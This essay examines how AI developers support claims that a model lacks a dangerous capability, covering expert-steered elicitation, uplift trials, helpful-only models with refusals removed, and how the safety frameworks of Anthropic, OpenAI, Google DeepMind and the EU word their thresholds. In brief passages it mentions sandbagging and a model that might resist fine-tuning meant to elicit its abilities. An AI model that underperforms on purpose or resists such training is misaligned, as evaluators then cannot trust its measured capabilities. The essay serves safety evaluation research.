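# Expert-steered capability elicitation and controlled uplift trials as evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

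## What an inability claim says and what can be measured

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model is too weak to cause or enable a stated harm, even without safeguards. For example, a developer might claim that a chatbot could not help a person with no biological training produce a dangerous virus, even if it answered every question. If the claim is true, the developer can release the model without adding filters, monitoring or user restrictions to prevent that harm.

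Automated tests supply part of the evidence for such claims, and tests with people supply much of the rest. In expert-steered elicitation, people skilled in the subject, in using models, or in both guide the model through a task to get the best result they can. In a controlled uplift trial, researchers compare what people achieve with the model to what similar people achieve without it, ideally assigning them to the two groups at random. Experts steering a model can succeed at a task 65% of the time, while access to the same model raises novices' success rate on that task by only three percentage points. Whether such results support a claim that the model "cannot help" depends on exactly what the developer claimed.

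### The argument behind the claim

Inability claims are usually part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026), leading AI developers' safety policies and international research agendas now refer to them.

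*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares a dangerous model to a robber who might steal a diamond. An infant cannot steal the diamond even if it is left unlocked, which illustrates inability. An adult in jail could steal it if the jail failed, which illustrates what the paper calls control, where monitoring or isolation keeps a capable system from doing damage. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes inability as the system not being capable of X "even absent any safeguards".

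Clymer and colleagues give the standard argument six premises:

- A red team, meaning a group that looks for ways to misuse the model, has listed strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at the task.
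- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will go on failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
- The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real users, and with the AI systems, at finding harmful strategies.

Of the premises, only the failure on the proxy tasks is a test result. The others are reasons to take that failure seriously, and most of the doubt is about them.

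A proxy task only has to ensure that if a model fails it, the real strategy is out of reach. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the harm is that terrorists develop a bioweapon from a chatbot's instructions, and the proxy is scoring more than 50% on a set of questions about the subject. A model could pass that test and still be of little use to a terrorist, which would give the developer a false alarm. The argument would fail if a model scored 40% and was useful anyway, for example because its users could look up whatever it got wrong.

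A developer can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, but to prove that the ability is missing, the developer must rule out that the testers simply failed to draw it out. Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools, training or human guidance. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues treated supervised fine-tuning (training the model on demonstrations of the task) as the gold standard, but they also listed ways it can miss an ability. The model might have a way to solve the task that the demonstrations don't contain, the demonstrations might be too few or too similar, the training run might go wrong, or a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. They conceded that nobody yet understood well when the method is reliable.

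The premise about the red team is the difficult one, because real users will try things that testers did not think of and will build new scaffolding, meaning software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Clymer and colleagues do not expect a red team to find the best scaffolding for a task. They want developers to show a margin of safety, for instance by testing easier versions of the task, since a model that fails even those is still some way from being able to do the real one. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues set a margin that covers a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus extra training with over 10% of the original pre-training compute. Once progress has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

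The template by Goemans and colleagues applies the same argument to cyberattacks, with stricter wording. Each risk model names a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. "Cannot uplift" means that the model cannot raise the non-expert's score to the level of the next actor up, whom they call a cybersecurity apprentice. Establishing that level requires testing real apprentices and real non-experts with only internet search. The amount of elicitation needed also depends on the actor. An argument about unsophisticated attackers may need little, but one about sophisticated attackers needs the best elicitation the testers can manage.

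### What "cannot help with X" leaves out

An inability claim is incomplete unless it specifies a user, a set of tools, a time limit, a task with a way of scoring it, and a comparison. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a checklist of ways an inability argument can fail, includes equivocation, which means using a key term without defining it or in shifting senses. The term "help" could easily be used this way.

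A small experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory illustrates how much the time limit alone can affect measured uplift. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a harmless protein-expression task in bacteria. Five had OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The second attempt therefore reduced the model's apparent contribution from 40 percentage points to 20, or from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3. Ten people are far too few to establish an effect of either size, and staff helped participants who were stuck, but the same arithmetic would apply in a large trial.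 The team concluded that uplift is "not well defined" as a notion, and that it becomes clearer once researchers specify the attacker and that person's resources.

How a study is scored can matter as much. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a study for Amazon across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. By one of their measures, the model gave expert-level instruction across the domains. But they could confirm only for the radiological domain that people with the model wrote materially better plans than people with a search engine. They also deliberately limited participants to a narrow range of expertise. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field, so the result doesn't show what a doctoral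 student would gain.

The baseline for measuring uplift can also vary. In the April 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A comparison with last month's model would be a different test and would usually show less uplift.

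### Four quantities on one task

Suppose that a developer has fixed the task, the scoring and the time limit. Four quantities are still available.

The *success of the model alone* is what the model achieves in an agent-only run, with tools but no human guidance. The *success of ordinary users with the model* is what people resembling the threat actor achieve when they use it as they see fit. *Success under expert steering* is what people achieve with the model when they know the subject or are practised in handling models. In an exercise described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the organisers separated these two kinds of skill and paired five biologists with specialists in language models. *Measured uplift* is the difference in outcomes between people with the model and a control group without it. An internet-only control group may use ordinary online sources but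 no language model.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that every uplift study should test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Without the model-alone condition, they point out, researchers can't tell whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. Conversely, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that scoring a model's single answer to each question, as most earlier benchmark studies did, could understate what people get by working with a model at length.

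The performance ceiling is the best result that a model and its users could reach within a stated budget. None of these quantities is that ceiling, because tests only find points below it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point more generally, about the worst behaviours that testers find. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

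The figures in the following table are invented. They describe a single task, with one scoring rule and one time limit.

| Who attempts the task (invented data) | Success with internet only | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6% | 9% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| Model-use specialist | no control group | 25% | unknown | unknown |
| Domain expert | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 1.3 |
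| Model alone | does not apply | 20% | does not apply | does not apply |

Experts gain five times as much as novices from this model by the difference in success rates, but novices gain more by the ratio. Both calculations are correct. The difference is the number of extra successes per hundred people who try, so it suits a question about one attacker of a known type. The ratio is the factor by which successes multiply, whatever the size of the group. Neither measure gives the total number of extra successes without a guess at how many people would try. With 1,000 novices and 20 experts, the model would add 30 successful novices and 3 successful experts, even though the difference is larger for experts.

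Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it allows comparison between tasks scored in different units. But the highest possible ratio depends on the baseline success rate. It is 2 for experts who already succeed half the time and almost 17 for novices who succeed 6% of the time. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning flag for a new capability, which seems right if the true baseline is zero. In a small trial, the true baseline may well be above zero, since five novices who each have a 6% chance of success would all fail about 73% of the time.

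Novices with the model score 9%, while the model alone scores 20%, so on this task novices would do better to hand the whole job to the model. Specialists with the model score 25%, but their uplift is unknown because nobody tested them without it. If we assume they know as little about the subject as the novices do, the model raises their score by 19 points, more than quadrupling it. The ceiling for the model and an expert together is at least 65%, but this reflects the expert's ability as well as the model's, since the experts would have scored 50% on their own.

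### Measured and judged uplift

Many reports of "uplift" have no control group. Anthropic's red-teaming experts, for instance, rate a model from 0 to 4 after working with it. A 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. An expert's rating of how much the model helped, made without a control group, is judged uplift. The scale's wording implies a comparison with what is possible without the model, but the expert has to make that comparison from memory and imagination.

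Expert-steered elicitation and uplift trials can both rely on expert opinion. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts graded participants' plans without knowing which participants had access to the model, and the uplift was the difference in average grade between the groups with and without it. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team reports rarely include a baseline such as the group without the model, which leaves open what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

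A judge can also be wrong in a way that a control group would expose. Several of the experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview agreed that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them cautioned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to spot errors outside one's own field. Ratings like these also mix speed with success. A domain expert in the invented table could honestly give a high mark to a model that saved three weeks of reading, and still finish the task only 15 points more often. But judged uplift needs only a handful of experts and no control group, so a developer can get it for tasks on which nobody will ever run a trial.

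### Why testers remove the refusals

Commercial models decline many questions about dangerous biology. A tester who records those refusals as failures is measuring the model's safeguards, but an inability claim is supposed to hold even without them. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version with its trained refusals largely removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a model as having its system-level filters switched off and showing no learned refusal behaviour. When the nonprofit tested GPT-5.6 Sol on evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, the version intended for release refused the task outright, while the helpful-only version set a new high score.

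Both methods need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. An expert who keeps meeting refusals spends the session getting round them, so the result partly measures skill at jailbreaking. In an uplift trial, participants whose requests are refused go back to the internet, which the control group is already using, and the gap between the groups shrinks for reasons unrelated to what the model can do. Anthropic therefore used helpful-only versions of Claude Mythos Preview for both its red teaming and its uplift trials.

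A cruder correction for question sets is to count every refusal or evasive answer as correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's score on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge as 63.33%. The correction raises it to 90.00%. OpenAI's threshold is the expert baseline of 80%, so whether the model exceeds it depends on how refusals are counted. The adjusted figure is deliberately high, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. It is hard to see how to make a similar correction in a trial with people, where a refusal changes everything the participant does next.

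Helpful-only models are imperfect stand-ins for released models. Anthropic's came from earlier snapshots than the models it released, and for Claude Mythos Preview it relied on automated tests to argue that the two had comparable abilities. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. Helpful-only versions also don't always score higher than ordinary ones. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, OpenAI's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. On a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. Where OpenAI had both scores for the protein test, it reported the higher one.

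## How safety frameworks word the capabilities to be ruled out

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that describe dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. Each capability description is a threshold, and a developer that reports a model is below it is claiming that the model lacks that capability (an inability claim). The threshold's wording determines what evidence could support the claim.

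Some thresholds concern marginal help, which a controlled uplift trial measures. Others concern absolute capability, which depends only on what the model can do. If a threshold is about replacing experts, testers need to know whether people with the model do as well as a scarce specialist would, and they can't learn that by comparing those people with a control group that has only the internet.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

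Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and its wording changed between the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

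Anthropic has kept the wording of CB-1 but no longer tries to show that its strongest models fall short of it. In April it found it hard to be confident either way but still applied the safeguards. The summary of the September card states more firmly that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section again calls this a conservative assumption.

Under the definition in Anthropic's April system card, a model reached the CB-2 threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and use weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded in the same card that on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help by making them more productive in general. A weapons team, like anyone else, can use a model to summarise papers and repair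 data-analysis scripts. The threshold would hardly distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one if it counted that kind of help.

Anthropic had intended a much larger change, comparable to having a world-leading expert continuously available. An older version of the policy had described raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Anthropic also reasoned that CB-2 had to require more than a good command of the published literature, since CB-1 already requires that. It therefore tested Mythos Preview against the standard it had intended, and wrote that it would probably revise the policy to match.

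Under the September wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic also asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to get from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

This changes the evidence needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team without a specialist completes a difficult design task 10% of the time, the same team with the model completes it 30% of the time, and a team with a specialist completes it 60% of the time. The model triples the first team's success rate, so it almost certainly gives significant help. But the team still succeeds only half as often as the team with a specialist, so the model has not replaced the specialist. An uplift trial that compared only the first two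 teams would bear directly on the April wording but would not settle the September question. A trial with specialists could understate what the model can do. If they succeed 60% of the time alone and 61% with the model, the measured uplift is tiny, even if the model could do a specialist's job for a team without one.

The new wording also makes some weaknesses more relevant. One reason Anthropic gives for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 is that the model tends to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. A model that needs an expert to check its work has not replaced the expert, but this weakness is poor evidence that the model can't help a team that already has one. The threshold also now covers the whole route from design to deployment, so a developer can argue that a model is below it by showing that the model fails badly at one essential step.

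After the revision, "below CB-2" rules out less than a reader of the April text would have assumed. A model could halve the time an expert team needs and still be below CB-2, and in April Anthropic was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up groups that already had the expertise. However, the older policy's comparison with a state-backed programme supports Anthropic's account that it always meant a demanding threshold. The revision also doesn't relax the threshold in every respect, since the new text refers to catastrophic harm and drops the comparison with COVID-19.

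Under earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic treated particular evaluations as able to "rule out" or "rule in" a capability. Since adopting version 3 in February 2026, it has put less emphasis on those terms and more on an overall judgement of risk, so how it interprets the policy's wording matters more than it used to.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance lets them do more than they could have done without the model. The framework counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so the level is close to CB-1. "High" requires an outcome as well as marginal help, because the novice must end up able to create the threat.

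*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The objection seems right. One novice in 10,000 is far too few for a trial with several hundred participants to detect. If the threshold requires all novices to succeed, a model that enabled half of them would still fall below it. Anthropic's "significantly help" also leaves the proportion unspecified.

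A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which again concerns help to a person. It can also complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat, using connected tools and equipment, without human intervention. Agent-only runs provide direct evidence about this second, absolute capability, but an uplift trial provides almost none.

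OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is also mostly absolute. A model can reach it by using tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human guidance. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, given its test results and expert assessments. A claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore fail because the evidence for it has become too weak, even if nobody has demonstrated the full capability.

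Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in terms of harm as well as capability. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a lower level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Both levels concern marginal help, but they are hard to test in an uplift trial because expected harm also depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success would do, and a trial measures neither. The wording also describes the actors by their resources and not their education, which leaves it unclear whether a trial should recruit poorly funded virologists or poorly funded beginners, since both seem to qualify.

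The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* as a minimum standard of practice. The chapter lists risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Lowering barriers mainly concerns people who could not otherwise carry out an attack, while increasing impact also concerns people who already could.

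The Code leaves the thresholds to developers. For each of these risks, a developer who signs it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A signatory therefore always has to defend a claim that its model lacks some capability, however capable its models become. A phrase like "significantly help" is probably not measurable until someone attaches a number to it.

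| Threshold | Whose ability matters | Comparison | What the wording is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | What they could do without the model | Marginal help |
| Anthropic, CB-2 in April 2026 | Expert-backed teams | As written, the team without the model; as intended, a world-leading expert | Marginal help as written, closer to replacement as intended |
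| Anthropic, CB-2 in September 2026 | Well-resourced teams | A team that recruits a leading specialist | Replacement of experts |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Marginal help, with a required outcome |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | An expert, or the model alone | No year given | Marginal help to the expert, or absolute capability |
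| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Marginal help, counted as expected harm |
| European Commission, listed weapons risk | Malicious actors | No year given | Marginal help |

### Choosing the baseline

A threshold about marginal help needs a baseline to measure that help against. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's April card uses a 2023 baseline, when people already had chatbots. Anthropic gives no year in the corresponding passage of its September card.

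An internet-only control group doesn't exactly match any of these baselines, because its members use today's internet. They can read everything scientists have published since 2021, and some of the pages they find were presumably written with AI. They may therefore do better than similar people would have done in 2021, and a trial would then understate uplift as OpenAI defines it. A trial could either overstate or understate uplift relative to Anthropic's 2023 baseline, because the control group has newer web pages but lacks the chatbots of 2023.

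These mismatches are probably unavoidable, but letting the baseline move with each release would be a more serious mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI, and that four successive models raise this to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. If the developer compares each model with the one before it, every release adds 5 points, and a rule with a 10-point threshold is never triggered. Against the original baseline, the second model has already added 10 points and the fourth has added 20. Ratios between successive models are even more misleading, because they fall from 2 to 1.5, 1.3 and 1.25 while the fourth model makes success five times as likely as it was without AI. A trial would have the same problem if its control group could use an earlier AI model.

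There is still good reason to ask what a release adds to the models people already have. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both consider this when they decide on safeguards, but keep the capability threshold tied to a fixed baseline. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind treats the existence of similarly capable public models with few protections as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Safeguard decisions seem the right place for this comparison, because a developer can then conclude that releasing a model would change little without having to claim that the model is harmless.

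Under the Code, the European Commission also lets a developer do less testing and reporting on a model that scores no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks. The developer can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Small increases could build up from one model to the next, but the reference model must either predate the Code or have gone through its own full risk assessment, which limits this buildup.

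### Matching the test to the threat actor

The frameworks also tie elicitation to the threat actor. The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing a capability, including through sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the tools and scaffolding that the model is likely to have in use. A trial in which novices prompt the model however they like would therefore be inadequate for a scenario about an expert-backed team. It matches the actor well in a scenario about novices, but it is hardly state-of-the-art elicitation. The natural solution is to run both novice trials and expert-led elicitation.

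OpenAI similarly aims to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding. If it plans to release a model's weights, which would let outsiders retrain the model, the tests should include fine-tuning. Google DeepMind wants evaluations to be conservative because other people may put much more effort into drawing out capabilities than a developer puts into assessing the risk.

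It is hard to match elicitation to an actor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation practices of eight developers with the Code's requirements. One practice it records is pass@5 scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The resulting score could be realistic for an expert who can recognise a successful attempt, but too high for a novice who can't and might act on a failed one.

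The Code lists human uplift studies only as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, red teaming and simulations. Its examples of good practice for these studies include large enough samples, measures of statistical power and blinded grading. OpenAI begins with automated evaluations. If the scores stay below levels set in advance, its internal safety group may conclude that the model has not reached the High threshold and recommend no further action. The group can ask for expert red teaming or laboratory studies, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI can therefore rule out a threshold about helping novices without testing any novices, provided that the automated tasks are sound proxies.

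## How experts push a model towards its best performance

Safety frameworks require testers to draw out roughly what the relevant threat actor could get from a model, but they mostly leave the method to the testers. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, describes its practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have, so a tester who skips this work may in effect be measuring a much weaker model.

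### From the first attempt to the last

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a second guide for testers, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automatically graded tests. It explicitly excludes expert assessment and uplift studies, but most of its advice also applies when people guide the model.

Testers begin by choosing a task, a scoring rule and a budget. The budget must cover computing, the number of attempts and the hours of skilled work, since a shortage of any of them can lower the model's score. AISI's checklist also calls for a pilot study and a baseline for measuring later improvements.

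Next they deal with refusals, usually by getting a helpful-only model. If they have to leave some safeguards on, the Network wants them to record this, along with any jailbreaks they tried and how well these worked.

Experts then give the model tools. AISI lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access, and scaffolds that have the model refine its answers or several copies of it criticise each other. A poor choice of tools or scaffold can affect the result more than everything else the experts do. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe a large hacking competition in which their organisation, Palisade Research, entered three agents. These solved 5, 3 and 2 of the 62 challenges, while another team's agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines, which Palisade hadn't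 built its software to do. Anyone who saw only Palisade's scores would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do.

Experts can break the task into parts, supply background that the model lacks, choose between its suggestions, and tell it to drop an approach that isn't working. Having a person in the loop doesn't by itself make a test expert-steered. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace et al., 2026) tested a system for finding security weaknesses in which a person ran every command the model proposed and returned the full output. But that person never chose an action, corrected the model or changed its plan, so the test was much closer to an agent-only run.

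After each round, the testers read the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. They look for failures that have little to do with ability, such as a misread instruction, a formatting error, or a refusal subtle enough to pass for a weak answer. They also check for successes that shouldn't count, such as those where the model found the answer online. They fix what they can, record what they changed and why, and try again.

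Repeated revision can also produce a set-up that works only on the questions used to develop it. To prevent this, the Network recommends splitting the test questions into three sets: two to five for exploration, roughly 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final measurement. A panel working on one or two long tasks can't split its tasks this way. By the third session its members know where the difficulties lie, so a success may partly reflect what they have learned. For an inability claim this is at least the safer error, because it makes the model look more capable than it is.

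Deciding when to stop is the least satisfactory step. A team can stop when it succeeds, when the budget runs out, or when several changes in a row bring no improvement. Such a plateau may end when somebody tries a different approach, so it may not be the model's limit. On one set of hacking exercises, the published success rate for GPT-4o was at most 40%. Petrov and Volkov report that another team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work. Developers who want to release a model also have a reason to stop early, so it is better to fix the budget and the stopping rule before anyone sees a score.

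### Knowledge, skill with models, and judgement

The people who guide a model contribute knowledge of the subject, skill in using models, and judgement about which outputs to trust. A person can easily have one of these without another.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking competition, where they could use a chat assistant running Claude models. Of the participants with little security knowledge but plenty of experience with AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Only three people had reasonable security knowledge but little experience with AI, and two of them also solved at most one. Skill with models apparently made up for some missing knowledge. The groups are small, though, and participants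 reported their own expertise. The study also measured AI experience by how many security challenges participants had solved with AI, which must partly reflect practice at hacking.

Subject knowledge helped in a different way. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and found that strong players offered hypotheses and passed on clues the model couldn't have seen, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies. Players who knew less gave the model too little context and then spent a long time refining an approach that could never have worked.

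Even the experts did little to check the model's suggestions. Most participants had said beforehand that they preferred to understand the model's code before running it, but they typically ran it and reported back within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions after looking at them. This probably did limited harm in a hacking competition, where a bad command often fails visibly and the hidden text is either right or wrong. An error in a biological plan might not show up for weeks, so an expert who accepts suggestions this readily could confidently steer the model towards failure.

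A panel with strong credentials can therefore still fail to get the model's best performance. A virologist with decades of laboratory experience may rarely have used a chatbot for difficult work. A prompting specialist may get a long, fluent plan from the model and not realise that one step is impossible. Pairing the two, as Anthropic has done, should supply both knowledge and skill with models, but it helps with judgement only if the biologist takes the time to check the output and the specialist is willing to start again.

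### A guided agent and a missing comparison

Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the competition's 17 challenges, which its organisers had written for the event. The best agent, a security company's product running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges without human help and scored 4,900 points out of 7,700. That would have put it second among the human teams. The researchers then asked the agent's developers to guide it in another attempt at the five challenges it had failed. The developers could watch its progress, give hints, install tools or carry out a step for it. The agent solved two more, which raised its score by 800 points to 5,700, enough for first place. Challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the two extra ones must have been an easy one and a medium one.

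A little guidance was sometimes enough for the agent to succeed. On one challenge, the agent working alone had used up its whole budget trying to run a program in an environment that could not display it. A person with relevant experience told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the code. The agent then solved the challenge without further help.

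It is harder to tell how much of the final success is due to the model. Some of the gain may have come from having another attempt. More importantly, nobody asked the developers to try the same challenges without the agent. The program in this example was a reverse-engineering challenge, and human teams solved challenges of that kind about 10 percentage points more often than the agents did, so the person who gave the hints might have solved it alone.

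If experts steering a model complete a task, and no comparison group of experts attempted it without the model, it is unclear how much the model contributed. A failure is easier to interpret. If skilled people can't finish the task with the model, the model hasn't enabled them to finish it, whatever they could have done alone. The missing group is therefore a more serious problem for a developer who wants to explain away a success than for one reporting a failure.

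Some larger competitions include teams without AI, but teams choose for themselves whether to use it. In the NeuroGrid competition, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 had only human members. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the teams with agents completed significantly more of the challenges. But strong teams may be more likely to use agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at a separate competition in 2026 used agents. The chief executive of the company that ran that competition said that AI appeared most often alongside some of the strongest practitioners. A simple comparison of success rates would therefore attribute some of the users' skill to the agents.

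### Why failures prove less than successes

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. A success like this shows that the ability exists, even if the elicitation was flawed. But how much the experts contributed still matters, because the Critical level mostly concerns what a model can do without human guidance. If experts had chosen every step, the result would have shown only what they and the model could do together.

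When a model fails a task, the result gives only a lower bound on its best possible performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited its best performance. With more training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with it, the model could succeed at a task it had failed.

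Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a different scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Testers have become more experienced since then, but the choice of scaffold can still make a large difference. In the study by Tang and colleagues, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 3, 7, 11 or 12 of the 17 challenges, depending on which of four agent frameworks they used. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model which narrowly fails every part of a task might learn what it lacks from information it sees while doing the whole task. Testing the parts separately would miss this.

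How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the ability existed, so the claim that failure doesn't provide strong evidence of inability probably goes too far. Suppose, with invented figures, that before the test there is a 30% chance that the model has some dangerous ability. If the team would find an existing ability 80% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to about 8%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%. Testers rarely know which of these detection rates is closer to their own.

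One team can underestimate a model's best performance. Petrov and Volkov used their own agent to set the difficulty of a hacking competition, aiming for challenges that AI would solve about half the time. Of the seven agents that entered, four solved 19 of the 20 challenges. One of the four took its designer 17 hours to develop, another took its team about 500 hours, and a third was Palisade's own adaptation of an ordinary coding agent. Prizes of $7,500 attracted the outside teams. Petrov and Volkov propose that developers offer such bounties to supplement their own testing, which seems sensible for testing hacking ability. It would be much harder in biology, where an open competition might mean giving strangers a helpful-only model.

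### Standing in for the attacker

Barnett and Thiergart concede that a human attacker can use only the abilities that people can elicit from a model, whereas an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no tester had found. To rule out misuse, testers therefore need to get at least as much from the model as an attacker would, even if that is less than the model's best possible performance.

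One name for this approach is human-bounding elicitation. The test team stands in for the threat actor, and the team's best result serves as an upper bound on what the actor could achieve. For the bound to be reliable, the team needs at least as much skill as the actor, including knowledge, practice with models, and judgement. It also needs as much labour, since ten experts working for a week are a poor substitute for a large group working for a year. Its methods must be at least as good as the actor's, including any the actor has kept secret.

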